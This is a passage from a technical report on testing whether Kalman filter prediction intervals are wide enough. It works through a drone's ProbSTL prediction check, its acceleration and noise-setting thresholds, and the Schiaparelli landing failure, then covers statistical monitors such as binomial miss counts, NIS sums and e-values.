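The drone's sensor is nearly perfect, so the probability for each axis is almost always 0 or 1, and the product of the two probabilities reaches 0.95 only when the deviation is below 2.30 m on both axes. This is the 2.30 m square from the previous section, and about one outcome in ten falls outside it even if the filter is calibrated.

The multiplication also makes the check stricter about the precision of the current estimate. When there is no deviation at all, both axes must still reach the square root of 0.95, which is 0.9747. A Gaussian distribution has that share of its probability within 2.236 standard deviations of its mean. The interval has to be at least that wide relative to the current estimate:

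1.96 S ≥ 2.236 s, or s ≤ 0.88 S

If the current standard deviation is more than about 0.88 times the predicted one, the check fails even when the prediction was exactly right. The paper does not mention this limit. For three axes, it would be 0.82.

Widening the square to 2.62 m restores 95% coverage for the two axes together and also relaxes this limit. In the formula, the 0.95 inside insidePI becomes 0.9747, so each interval extends 2.236 S from its mean, and an exact prediction passes as long as s is no larger than S.

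Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the errors on the two axes are independent. They are independent in the drone's filter, because nothing in F, Q or R links one axis to the other. If a car's position error lies mainly along its direction of travel, its north and east errors are usually correlated, so the product is only an approximation.

### When no new readings arrive

The check needs a current estimate that is much more precise than the old prediction, and only new readings can supply one. De Leng and Heintz (2019) point out in *Approximate Stream Reasoning with Metric Temporal Logic under Uncertainty* that progression similarly assumes complete information about each state, which is a problem when some is missing. If the position sensor fails, the effect on the prediction check depends on how the software handles the missing readings.

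The monitor runs only when a reading arrives. This follows the literal definition of ProbSTL, which evaluates formulas at the signal's sample times. Without readings, the monitor evaluates nothing and raises no alarms, and the last result, probably a pass, stays in place. If readings resume after a gap of more than two seconds, the stored state nearest to "one second ago" is the current one, so the monitor compares the estimate with itself and reports a violation, as it does at start-up.

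When the monitor runs on a clock and the filter extrapolates from the last reading, the current estimate is itself a prediction, and its uncertainty grows with time. If the filter covers the time since the last reading in a single step, s/S equals that time in seconds. The two-axis check must therefore fail after 0.88 s, even if the drone is exactly where the filter predicts. If the filter advances in steps of 0.02 s while the stored predictions still cover a full second in one step, the check fails after about 1.1 s.

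**The software repeats the last reading as if it were new.** The filter's velocity estimate soon drops to nearly zero. If the drone was flying along one axis at 5 m/s, it now appears to have stopped, and the check fails after 0.46 s because the old predictions placed it further along. At speeds below 2.3 m/s, the deviation never reaches the 2.30 m needed to fail the check. Once the older predictions have passed through the monitor, the newer ones match the frozen readings, and the check passes indefinitely even though the drone is still moving.

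None of these results tells us anything about the width of the intervals. A monitor should therefore check the age of the last real reading separately and report "no result" when that reading is too old. Tiger and Heintz acknowledged the underlying problem when describing an earlier logic, which cannot distinguish a new observation with an unchanged value from the old observation.

### The five manoeuvres

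Tiger and Heintz tried the check on five simulated flights near the edge of a permitted area, which they label C1 to C5.

| Flight | Manoeuvre | Prediction check |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | To a point close to the restricted area | passed |
| C2 | To a point close to the restricted area, at high speed | violated |
| C3 | To a point far inside the restricted area | passed |
| C4 | Into the restricted area and straight back | passed |
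| C5 | Into the restricted area, a drawn-out U-turn, then a sudden fast return | violated |

The results do not depend on whether the drone crossed the boundary. Its predictions passed in C3 and C4, although it entered the restricted area, and failed in C2, where it was heading for a point 1.5 m short of the boundary. Tiger and Heintz attribute both violations to speeds and accelerations greater than the process noise allowed for, but they note that violations can have other causes.

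In C2 the drone also violated the safety rule that requires a probability above 0.95 of being inside the permitted area one second later. Tiger and Heintz attribute this to poor predictions at high speed. But with the published settings, the drone would have violated the rule at the end of that flight even if the predictions had been accurate, because a standard deviation of 1.172 m gives a drone hovering 1.5 m from the boundary only a 90% probability of being inside. A violation of the safety rule is therefore not evidence that the predictions were wrong, so the separate check is useful.

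The lack of failed comparisons in C1, C3 and C4 suggests that the intervals were wider than necessary for slow flight, since a calibrated filter would fail about one comparison in ten. This is consistent with the filter having been tuned for lower velocities.

The experiment shows that the formula can separate slow flights from fast ones when the difference is large, but not how reliably it does so. All five flights took place in one simulator, without hardware, and used a position sensor far better than most real ones. For each violation, the paper shows the first prediction that failed, but not how many others failed or by how much. It reports rates of caught violations and false alarms only for the separate altitude experiment, not for this formula.

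### Earlier and later versions of the check

Tiger and Heintz proposed this idea before ProbSTL, in *Stream Reasoning using Temporal Logic and Predictive Probabilistic State Models* (2016). In their proposal, a drone compares its estimated position with the prediction it made three seconds earlier and stops its work if the two are less than 50% similar. They suggested measuring similarity with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Their formula delays the first comparison by three seconds, which avoids the start-up problem.

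Similarity is a poor test of whether an interval is wide enough, because a precise estimate and a vague prediction have very different distributions even when their means coincide. If similarity is one minus the Hellinger distance, an exact one-second prediction by the simulated drone would score less than 1% on one axis, because its standard deviation is more than 10,000 times that of the current estimate. The 2020 formula avoids this problem by testing whether the estimate lies inside the interval.

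By then the authors treated the two questions as distinct. Tiger (2019) had presented ProbSTL at a workshop and listed "Are the predictions reliable?" as one of its uses. *Spatio-Temporal Learning, Reasoning and Decision-Making with Robot Safety Applications*, a research summary by Tiger and Heintz (2020), lists two constraints for a robot to verify while it operates: that earlier predictions were similar enough to what happened, and that predictions are unlikely to understate uncertainty.

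The closest later work, *Enhancing Lattice-based Motion Planning with Introspective Learning and Reasoning*, has the same purpose and uses the same simulated drone, but replaces both the filter's predictions and the formula. The drone's planner builds each route from 104 short standard movements. The software learns from recorded flights where the drone normally is at each moment of a movement, with a probability region around that position. A monitor then checks during later flights whether the drone stays inside the region often enough. The paper cites ProbSTL but argues that normal behaviour can be "incredibly challenging" to specify in such a language. It also says that treating a single departure from the region as abnormal is naive, since even a correct region does not contain every outcome. The same objection applies to the 2020 formula, which reports a violation after a single miss.

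Quansah and Bonnah also cite ProbSTL, but their tool does not compare old predictions with later estimates. Linköping University's staff profile *Mattias Tiger* describes his current work as extending self-monitoring from single robots, as in ProbSTL, to teams of robots that monitor one another. His project for 2026 to 2031, described in the university's *AI for Safety-Critical Systems*, combines temporal logic with learned models of normal behaviour. The planned tests start in simulation, then move to the university's drone laboratory and finally to pilot studies with partners. The project description does not mention ProbSTL or the prediction check.

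## Why the intervals fail when motion is faster or noise is mis-set

Tiger and Heintz attribute the failed predictions in flights C2 and C5 to both speed and acceleration. A constant-velocity filter can handle a high speed if it is steady, but its predictions fail when the velocity changes. Speed matters because a faster drone's velocity can drop by more when it slows down.

The paper gives no limits for how fast the motion can be or how far off the noise setting can be. The thresholds below were calculated by hand from its published settings and should be checked in simulation before anyone relies on them.

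### Steady speed and steady acceleration

Suppose the drone flies in a straight line at 17 m/s, the top speed of the real M100. Once the velocity estimate has reached 17 m/s, the filter predicts that the drone will move 17 m in the next second. The error is zero, just as it would be at 1 m/s.

The velocity estimate takes time to adjust when the drone changes speed. At each reading, the filter multiplies the innovation by a velocity gain and adds the result to its velocity estimate. With the drone's settings, this gain is the covariance of 0.00497 divided by the position variance of 0.000549, or 9.05 per second. Over a step of 0.02 s, the correction removes 18.1% of the gap between the estimated velocity and the drone's average velocity since the last reading. Within 0.1 s of a sudden change of speed, the estimate has made up about 63% of the difference.

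Under a steady acceleration a, the estimate never catches up. It settles at a constant lag, at which each correction just matches the velocity gained in one step, 0.02a. The average velocity during a step is 0.01a higher than the velocity at its start, so

0.181 × (lag + 0.01a) = 0.02a

which gives a lag of 0.10a. Over one second, this lag puts the prediction 0.1a metres short, and the acceleration during that second adds another 0.5a. The total error of 0.6a metres reaches the edge of the 2.30 m interval at about 3.8 m/s². (The limit of 4.6 m/s² in the first section assumed a perfect velocity estimate.) A quadcopter that holds its height accelerates at 3.8 m/s² when it tilts by about 21°, well within the M100's maximum of 35°.

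The check treats each axis separately, so whether a manoeuvre passes also depends on its direction relative to the coordinate axes. If the drone accelerates at 45° to both axes, the component along each axis is only 0.71a, so the drone can reach 5.4 m/s² before the check fails.

### Stopping, starting and turning

An acceleration of 3.8 m/s² produces the full error only if it lasts more than a second, and by then the velocity has changed by over 4 m/s. A slow drone cannot lose that much speed by braking to a stop. Even if it stopped instantly, it would fall short of its predicted position by only its former speed times one second, so a drone flying below 2.3 m/s cannot leave the interval this way. At higher speeds, the result depends on how hard the drone brakes.

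| Deceleration | Lowest speed at which braking to a stop breaks the interval |
|---|---|
| 3.8 m/s² or less | none |
| 4 m/s² | 4.2 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 3.2 m/s |
| 6.9 m/s² (35° tilt) | 2.8 m/s |
| instant stop | 2.3 m/s |

For example, a drone moving at 4 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 0.8 s, after travelling 1.6 m. The prediction made at the start of braking put it 4 m ahead, so the error is 2.4 m. Predictions made about a tenth of a second later are off by 2.6 m, because the velocity estimate has not yet caught up with the braking.

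Starting from rest produces the same errors in the opposite direction, with the same limits. Reversing is worse, because a drone that turns back at the same speed can end up twice as far from its predicted position as one that stops. Only a drone that never exceeds 1.15 m/s along either axis will stay inside the interval whatever manoeuvre it makes.

In C2 the drone flew 3.5 m from its starting point and stopped. If it accelerated and braked at the same rate, its predictions left the interval once that rate exceeded about 4.4 m/s², which corresponds to a top speed of 3.9 m/s. Both values are ordinary for a quadcopter, so a short, fast flight is enough to make the intervals fail.

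Turning at constant speed, as in the U-turn of C5, also changes the velocity, and the acceleration equals the speed squared divided by the radius. A turn with a radius of 2 m is harmless at 2 m/s, where the acceleration is 2 m/s², but at 4 m/s it requires 8 m/s². Since the U-turn was drawn out, the sudden return is the more likely cause of the violation. Tiger and Heintz do not state the drone's speed or acceleration in either flight, so neither flight can be compared directly with these thresholds.

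### Random noise and deliberate manoeuvres

Q represents unmodelled motion as a series of independent random pushes, most of which cancel out over time. The drone's Q gives the velocity change a standard deviation of 0.21 m/s over a single 0.02 s step, but only 1.5 m/s over fifty steps.

When the drone brakes, all fifty pushes are in the same direction. At 5 m/s², each one changes the velocity by 0.1 m/s, less than half a standard deviation, so no single step looks unusual. After a second they add up to 5 m/s, more than three standard deviations for a one-second change. A test of one innovation at a time would probably miss this braking, but the one-second comparison detects it.

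An engineer can cover deliberate manoeuvres by raising Q until the intervals are wide enough. To allow for a steady acceleration of 6.9 m/s², the half-width would have to be 4.1 m, which means replacing the 1.5 in Q with 2.7. A hovering drone would then have to stay 3.5 m from the nearest edge of the permitted area, instead of 1.9 m, to satisfy the one-second safety rule.

The form of Q matters as well as its size. If the filter predicts in fifty small steps, which narrows the interval to 1.96 m, the acceleration threshold drops from 3.8 to 3.3 m/s². Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, use a matrix that avoids this dependence on step length. For acceleration noise of strength q, it has these terms on each axis:

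- position variance: qΔ³/3
- covariance of position and velocity: qΔ²/2
- velocity variance: qΔ

With q = 2.25, the other matrix has the same velocity term as the drone's filter, and its position noise over one second is 0.75 m² however many steps the filter takes. For a single step of 0.02 s, its position term is only 0.000006 m², 75 times smaller than the drone's. The drone's larger term acts like random jumps of about 2 cm per step, unrelated to velocity, so the filter gives too little weight to the distance covered as evidence of speed. This explains most of the lag. With the other matrix, the lag would shrink from 0.10a to less than 0.01a. But the interval would also shrink, to 1.71 m, so the better velocity estimate would not help much, and the threshold would be about 3.4 m/s².

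### Wrong values of Q and R

Scaling Q and R by the same factor changes the filter's intervals but not its estimates, so checking the accuracy of the estimates won't reveal the mistake. If an engineer divides both by four, the filter's covariance P also settles at a quarter of its former value. The gain is a ratio of these quantities, so the factor cancels, and the filter produces exactly the same positions and velocities as before. Its standard deviations halve, however, which shrinks the drone's interval from 2.30 m to 1.15 m on either side and reduces the coverage of a previously calibrated filter from 95% to 67%.

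The drone's R is almost zero, so the next table assumes a noisier position sensor, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, to make the effects of a wrong R easier to see. The coverage figures also assume that the drone's real motion matches the correct Q, with a position noise variance of 1.125 m² over one second. The last column gives the steady acceleration at which the average error reaches the edge of the interval.

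| Settings | Half-width | Coverage | Acceleration threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q and R correct | 2.83 m | 95% | 3.3 m/s² |
| Q four times too small | 1.59 m | 71% | 1.5 m/s² |
| R four times too small | 2.61 m | 92% | 3.5 m/s² |
| R four times too large | 3.17 m | 97% | 3.1 m/s² |
| both four times too small | 1.41 m | 67% | 1.6 m/s² |

If Q is too small, the interval narrows and the velocity estimate responds more slowly to real changes. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design* gives an extreme example of this slow response.

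In this 2026 paper, a constant-velocity filter tracked the direction of an SR-71, a fast reconnaissance aircraft, through a banked turn. With a well-chosen Q, the typical error was 77 arcseconds. With a Q about 4,500 times smaller, the filter failed to follow the turn and the error rose to 778 arcseconds, above the limit of 720.

If R is too small, the filter treats sensor noise as motion. In the table, this lowers coverage by only three percentage points, because most of the uncertainty one second ahead comes from Q. The effect on the current position estimate is much larger, and its 95% interval would contain the drone only about 73% of the time. This is a problem because the monitor uses the current estimate to judge old predictions. *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification* (2026) measured the coverage of a Kalman filter's 90% intervals when the sensor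 noise did not match R, using a tracking simulation with a constant-velocity model. Coverage was 90% with correct settings, but across all tests the median was 64% and the lowest was 27%.

Overstating R widens the interval, but it also makes the filter treat real changes of velocity as sensor noise, so its estimate lags further behind. In the table, the extra lag outweighs the extra width, and the interval fails at a lower acceleration than with the correct R.

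*Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers* (2024) proves that any error in Q, including overstating it, makes the real error covariance larger than it would be with the correct value.

When the noise settings are right, the filter's stated uncertainty can be very accurate. *Kalman Filtering Based Flight Management System Modeling for AAM Aircraft* (2026) simulated 500 flights at each of five levels of process noise and gave the filter the correct level each time. The predicted spread was between 0.97 and 1.02 times the actual error. This confirms the filter's equations, but the simulated aircraft moved exactly as the filter's model assumed, and a real aircraft would not.

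### Fast flight and the limits of retuning

Speed can affect R even though it does not break the motion model. *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (2026) describes a drone that navigates at up to 30 m/s with a thermal camera and inertial sensors. At high speed, motion blur made image features harder to track, vibration degraded the inertial readings, and disturbances caused altitude errors of more than 15 m. An R measured in slow flight would be too small under these conditions, so steady fast flight can produce overconfident estimates.

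Sometimes no value of R is right. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) simulates a mobile network that tracks a drone by radio. The filter's R was realistic because it came from measured errors. Even so, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), which compares real errors with the filter's covariance, averaged 23.29 instead of the expected 4, so typical errors were about 2.4 times as large as the covariance implied. The paper attributes this partly to the motion model, which assumed constant velocity and a fixed height.

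A better model can help more than better noise settings, as Pliska, Vrba and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agile Vision-Based Multi-UAV Flight*, found when they used a camera on one drone to track another. Their simulated flights had maximum accelerations of 3 to 21 m/s². They compared several filters by their average velocity error:

| Filter | Average velocity error |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity, simple Q | 2.30 m/s |
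| Constant velocity, Q with separately adjustable terms | 0.74 m/s |
| Constant acceleration, simple Q | 0.79 m/s |
| Constant acceleration, plus the observed drone's tilt | 0.43 m/s |

An error of 2.30 m/s in the velocity estimate would by itself shift a one-second prediction by 2.30 m. The more flexible Q removed about two thirds of that error, but tilt added information that no noise setting can supply. A quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so the camera can detect a manoeuvre before the drone has moved far. The best filter without tilt registered changes in acceleration about 0.3 s after they happened, in both gentle and violent manoeuvres.

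Tilt mattered when a simulated follower drone had to predict its leader's path 1.4 s ahead. Without tilt, the follower became unstable while hovering and lost sight of the leader within about five seconds. With tilt, it followed sideways manoeuvres of more than 2 g. Pliska and colleagues measured accuracy, not coverage, so their results do not show whether any of these filters' intervals were wide enough.

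### Automatic tuning before deployment

Engineers often choose Q and R by trial and error. Automatic tuning uses a search program that runs the filter on recorded or simulated flights, scores the result and tries new values. The score determines which mistakes the program can find.

Many programs for tuning filters score them on accuracy. Pliska and colleagues tuned each filter ten times with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, to minimise the estimation error. The final scores differed between runs by less than 1% for most filters, but by up to 175% for those with a more flexible process noise covariance, Q. Extra noise parameters can therefore make a filter harder to tune reliably, even when they improve it.

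Cheng, Kang and Xiong (2025), in *Simultaneous Calibration of Noise Covariance and Kinematics for State Estimation*, tuned the estimator of a B1 four-legged robot against positions from a motion-capture system. The velocity error fell from 0.266 to 0.061 m/s, and was 0.071 m/s on a part of the recording not used for tuning. The tuning also corrected the assumed leg dimensions, so the noise settings account for only part of the improvement.

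Mistakenly dividing both Q and R by four leaves every estimate unchanged, so scores of this kind cannot reveal the error. They can be used to find the right ratio between the noise settings, but not the right interval width.

A consistency score compares a filter's errors with its stated uncertainty. NEES uses the errors in the state estimate, so it requires ground truth. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) needs only sensor readings because it uses the innovations, which are the differences between the actual readings and those the filter predicted. If the filter is correctly tuned, the average NIS equals the number of quantities the sensor measures. In 2018 Chen and colleagues proposed tuning filters on either score with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the score to choose which settings to try next.

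Chen, Biggie and colleagues found in a 2023 paper that a correct average NIS does not guarantee correct settings. In a simulated two-axis tracking problem, their search returned settings that differed greatly from the true ones but gave the same average NIS of 2.

| Setting | True value | Value found |
|---|---|---|
| Process noise, first axis | 1 | 0.855 |
| Process noise, second axis | 2 | 3.000 |
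| Measurement noise, first axis | 0.2 | 0.122 |
| Measurement noise, second axis | 0.1 | 0.294 |

Both settings were too small on the first axis and too large on the second, so the overconfidence and excessive caution cancelled out. The spread of the NIS values did differ, and the improved score takes it into account. The score also combines results from several prediction lengths, because many pairs of Q and R look equally good at a single length. If a safety rule uses predictions one second ahead, it makes sense to include that length.

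A simpler remedy is to leave the estimates alone and multiply the stated uncertainty by a constant. *GAIT* (2026), which estimates a legged robot's motion from its inertial and leg sensors, calculated this constant from walks on rubber. Applying it reduced the average NEES, scaled so that 1 is ideal, from 5.08 to 1.17. On other surfaces, the scaled intervals of three standard deviations contained between 98.3% and 99.7% of outcomes, depending on the axis. They should contain 99.7% if errors are Gaussian, so misses on the worst axis were still about six times too frequent.

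Some filters instead adjust their noise settings during operation. Tuning before deployment can account only for conditions that the recordings or simulations contain.

### The Schiaparelli landing

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Mars lander Schiaparelli because the lander rotated in a way its designers had not modelled. ESA's *ExoMars 2016* (2017) presents the inquiry board's findings.

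The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). As it inflated, the lander began to swing about 2.5 times per second, and its rotation rate exceeded the maximum that the onboard sensor could measure. The sensor then set a flag, and while it was set, the guidance software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were rotating steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The estimated orientation was wrong by about 165°, nearly upside down.

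The project team believed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds. *Schiaparelli investigation update; crash site in color from HiRISE* (Lakdawalla, 2016), citing an ESA statement, reported that it lasted about a second. An object rotating at 150° per second turns only about 2° in 15 milliseconds, and the inquiry board concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only that long.

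The lander's radar later measured the distance to the ground correctly, but the software combined this distance with the wrong orientation and calculated a negative altitude. An onboard check found that the radar and the motion estimate disagreed for more than five seconds. The software still used the radar data, because landing without them was impossible, and kept using the wrong orientation. It released the parachute and fired the thrusters for three seconds instead of thirty. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h.

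The designers had tested the landing in many simulations with randomly varied conditions, but their parachute model left out the rapid changes in the canopy's area that occur at supersonic speed. The rotation rate still exceeded 150° per second in one simulation, but the team did not investigate how the system would behave in worse conditions. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran simulations with a more detailed parachute model, and the rotation rate exceeded the sensor's limit in a significant number of them. Tolker-Nielsen's report concludes that such rates "were to be expected".

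Unlike the simulated drone's failure, Schiaparelli's involved a sensor with a hard limit and software that handled that limit badly. In both cases, however, the error built up in one direction instead of averaging out like random noise. The lander's checks also made no allowance for error in the orientation estimate, which amounts to giving it an interval of zero width.

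## How many misses show that the intervals are too narrow

Tiger and Heintz's formula fails at the first miss, although a correct 95% interval misses the outcome one time in twenty. On one axis, the chance of no misses in 25 independent checks is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. On two axes, it is about 8%.

A rule that forbids every miss therefore requires much wider intervals than the 95% intervals in its formula. Suppose an engineer wants 95% of ten-minute flights to finish without an alarm, with one check per second on one axis. Each of the 600 intervals must then contain the outcome with probability 0.95^(1/600), or 99.991%. For a Gaussian distribution, this takes 3.93 standard deviations on either side, so the half-width of the drone's interval must grow from 2.30 m to 4.6 m. An engineer who raises Q until the alarms stop will end up with intervals of roughly that size.

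### Counting misses

The simplest alternative is to allow a certain number of misses. If the filter is calibrated and the checks are independent, the number of misses in n checks follows a binomial distribution:

P(k misses) = C(n, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k checks out of n. In 100 checks, a calibrated filter misses five times on average. It misses nine or more times with probability 6.3%, and ten or more times with probability 2.8%. To keep false alarms below 5%, the monitor should raise an alarm at ten misses. The table shows how often it would do so at different true coverage rates.

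| True coverage | Chance of ten or more misses in 100 checks |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 85% | 94% |
| 80% | 99.8% |

The test reliably detects a coverage of 80%, but almost half the time it fails to detect a coverage of 90%, at which misses are twice as frequent as stated.

The 0.05 in the formula has to equal the probability that a calibrated filter fails the check. A calibrated filter fails the two-axis check 9.75% of the time, so it would reach ten misses in about half of all batches of 100. The correct limit for two axes is 16. With a noisy sensor or a short horizon, a calibrated filter fails even more often, so the limit has to be higher still.

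Repeating the test also adds false alarms. With one check per second, an hour of flight contains 36 batches of 100, and a calibrated filter has a 64% chance of reaching ten misses in at least one. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, measured a similar effect with a t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages, on 600 simulated forecasts. The test should have given a false positive 5% of the time, but the rate rose to 12% when they also checked after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped at the first significant result.

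### Using the size of the errors

A count treats a miss by 10 cm and a miss by 10 m alike. The NEES, one of the scores for tuning filters, takes the size of the error into account:

NEES = (x_true − x)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x_true − x)

On one axis, the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) is the squared error divided by the stated variance, so a 95% interval misses when the NEES exceeds 1.96², or 3.84. If the filter is correct, the NEES follows a chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables. The number of variables in the sum, called the degrees of freedom, equals the number of quantities in the state.

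*A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) gives the usual test for an average over N simulated runs. N times the average follows a chi-square distribution with N times more degrees of freedom than a single run has. For 50 runs and a state of four quantities, the average should lie between 3.25 and 4.82 in 95% of cases. A safety monitor needs only the upper limit, because a low value means the filter's error estimates are too large.

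In flight, where ground truth is rarely available, a monitor can use the NIS instead:

NIS = (z − H x⁻)ᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹ (z − H x⁻)

The matrix in the middle is the inverse of the variance that the filter expects for the innovation. For the simulated drone, this variance is 0.00055 m² on each axis. An innovation of 5 cm therefore gives an NIS of about 4.6, which is above the 95% limit of 3.84. (These limits apply only if the filter uses every reading, since a gate changes the distribution, as *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows.)

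One reading contains little information. In *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency*, Piché (2014) simulated a moving target whose real noise variance was ten times the value in the filter. The NIS of a single reading exceeded its upper limit only 27% of the time, whether the error was in Q or in R.

A correct filter's innovations are independent, so a monitor can sum several NIS values and compare the total with a chi-square distribution that has more degrees of freedom. Summing raised Piché's detection rates to 63% for Q and 66% for R. The paper gives the window as five readings, but its limits of 3.25 and 20.48 are those for ten. With correct settings, a sum of five would fall below 3.25 about a third of the time, but the paper reports 2%, so the window was probably ten readings long.

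Extra sensors help detect an error in R but not in Q. When Piché simulated five position readings at every step, the single-step test detected the wrong R 95% of the time and the wrong Q only 28% of the time. Differences among the five readings reflect the sensor noise but not Q, because all five measure the same movement.

*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Cline, Macaranas and Farzan, 2026) used NIS values over a window of 15 readings to monitor the progress of four simulated robots. R was set for sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.007. Detection accuracy was 47% when the actual standard deviation was 0.009, and 93% when it was 0.0102. The noise variance therefore had to be about twice the assumed value before detection became reliable. In one run, the monitor declared the fault 11 steps (1.1 seconds) after it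 began.

Cline and colleagues also require several threshold crossings in a row before declaring a fault. If each crossing has a false-alarm probability α, they estimate that requiring K in a row lowers the probability to about α^K and delays detection by at least K − 1 steps. This estimate assumes that successive results are independent, but successive windows of 15 readings share 14 readings, so the real reduction must be smaller.

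Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2020) object in *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* that a windowed average doesn't indicate how much evidence supports it. Their method reports a separate uncertainty, which is high when the monitor has received few readings.

Adding up NIS values does not help to detect steady braking, because each innovation stays small. When the simulated drone brakes at 5 m/s², each innovation is about 1.1 cm, while the filter expects a standard deviation of 2.3 cm. The NIS is therefore only about 0.22, well below its expected average of 1. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026) uses the average NIS to tune and check the filter of a soft swimming robot, and treats a very low average as a sign that the filter is too conservative. But the braking drone's one-second predictions miss their intervals. A monitor for a one-second safety rule therefore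 has to test one-second predictions, even if it also uses the NIS.

### E-values

A monitor that runs throughout a flight needs a test that stays valid no matter how often it checks the result. E-values make this possible. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings from betting against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence that the hypothesis is false.

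Here the hypothesis is that the intervals have a coverage of at least 95%. The engineer also chooses an alternative, such as a coverage of 80%. The monitor starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it after each check by the probability of the result under the alternative, divided by its probability under the hypothesis:

- after a miss: 0.20 / 0.05 = 4
- after a hit: 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.842

If the coverage is exactly 95%, the average factor is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the coverage is higher, the evidence shrinks on average, so the test never penalises a filter for intervals that are too wide.

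If the alarm triggers when the evidence reaches 20, a calibrated filter has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, no matter how long the flight lasts. This follows from a theorem by Jean Ville. Three misses at the start raise the evidence to 4, 16 and then 64, so the third one triggers the alarm. The misses need not be consecutive, and any three within the first nine checks are enough. For example, the sequence hit, miss, miss, hit, miss gives 0.84, 3.4, 13.5, 11.3 and 45.

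If the coverage is 80% from the start, the alarm takes about 25 checks on average. If it is 90%, the evidence slowly shrinks, and the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. The break-even coverage is 89%. An alternative of 90% would detect this smaller failure, but only after about 160 checks, because each miss would only double the evidence. Valentin lists having to choose an alternative as a limitation of the method. Henzi and Ziegel run several alternatives side by side and average the results, which is valid because an average of e-values is also an e-value. With two alternatives, the average reaches 20 by the time either product reaches 40.

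An alarm still counts if the evidence later falls. Valentin tested a year of daily temperature forecasts, and the evidence against their 90% intervals passed 20 between day 100 and day 150, then dropped below it again. Checking only the final value would have missed this. The forecasts may have been overconfident for part of the year, or this may have been one of the false alarms that the 5% limit allows.

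### The delay after a clean record

Every hit reduces the evidence, so after many good predictions the monitor reacts slowly when the predictions become worse. After 50 hits in a row, the evidence is 0.00019, and it takes nine consecutive misses to raise it to 20. After 100 hits, it takes 15.

A calibrated filter with the usual share of misses causes the same problem. After ten minutes of one check per second, the evidence has shrunk to about 10⁻²⁴. If the coverage then drops to 80%, the alarm takes another seven minutes to go off.

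One remedy is to reset the evidence to 1 at fixed times or at known changes, such as a switch to a faster flight mode. Each reset gives a calibrated filter another chance to raise a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher. For 12 planned resets, a threshold of 240 limits the overall probability of a false alarm to 5%. Starting from 1, four misses in a row raise the evidence to 4⁴ = 256, which exceeds that threshold.

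A second remedy is to give the evidence a floor of 1. Before each check, the monitor raises any lower value to 1, so a good record cannot delay a later alarm. This is a version of CUSUM, a classic method for detecting changes. *E-detectors* (2022) generalises it and describes another version that starts a new product at every check and sums all the products. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the memory needed for each assumed alternative stays constant, however long the monitor runs.

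With the floor, a calibrated filter will eventually cause a false alarm, and the threshold is a lower bound on the average number of checks before that happens. With a threshold of 20, that average could be as low as 20 checks. At one check per second, the threshold has to be 3,600 to guarantee an average of at least an hour between false alarms. Six misses in a row then trigger the alarm, and a drop to 80% coverage triggers it after about a minute, even if the filter has worked well for hours.

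Knowing when the change began also helps, because an engineer can then look at what the robot was doing at the time. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring credit-risk models, mentions a tool called PITMonitor that combines e-values with an estimate of when the change happened.

### Rejecting only overconfidence

Valentin proposes tests that reject a predictor only for overconfidence. The binomial count above already does this, since it has no lower limit on the number of misses. But it covers only one level, and a predictor may be overconfident at another. Testing ten levels separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, could raise the overall false-alarm rate to about 40%.

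Valentin therefore uses a single test for all levels. For each outcome, the monitor calculates

v = |2u − 1|

where u is the share of the predicted distribution that lies below the outcome. The value v is the level of the narrowest central interval that contains the outcome, so an outcome on the edge of the 95% interval has a v of 0.95. The test finds the level at which observed coverage falls furthest short of stated coverage, and rejects the predictor if this shortfall exceeds

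√(ln(1/α) / 2N)

α is the permitted false-alarm rate and N is the number of independent checks. If α is 5%, the limit is 12.2 percentage points for 100 checks and 6.4 points for 365.

Testing all levels at once makes the test less sensitive at any one level. If only the 95% intervals were too narrow, the test would reject the filter at 18 or more misses in 100 checks, while the binomial count would reject it at ten or more. The binomial count is the better choice for a safety rule that uses only the 95% level.

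With enough data, either test will reject a filter for a trivial error. In 10,000 independent checks, a true coverage of 94% produces about 600 misses, while the binomial limit is about 537. Valentin therefore allows a tolerance, typically one to five percentage points. With a tolerance of two points, the binomial test assumes 93% coverage instead of 95%, and the limit for 100 checks rises from 10 misses to 12. The engineer has to choose the tolerance on safety grounds before seeing the data, because a tolerance chosen afterwards could excuse almost any result.

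### Does the one-sided test ignore bias?

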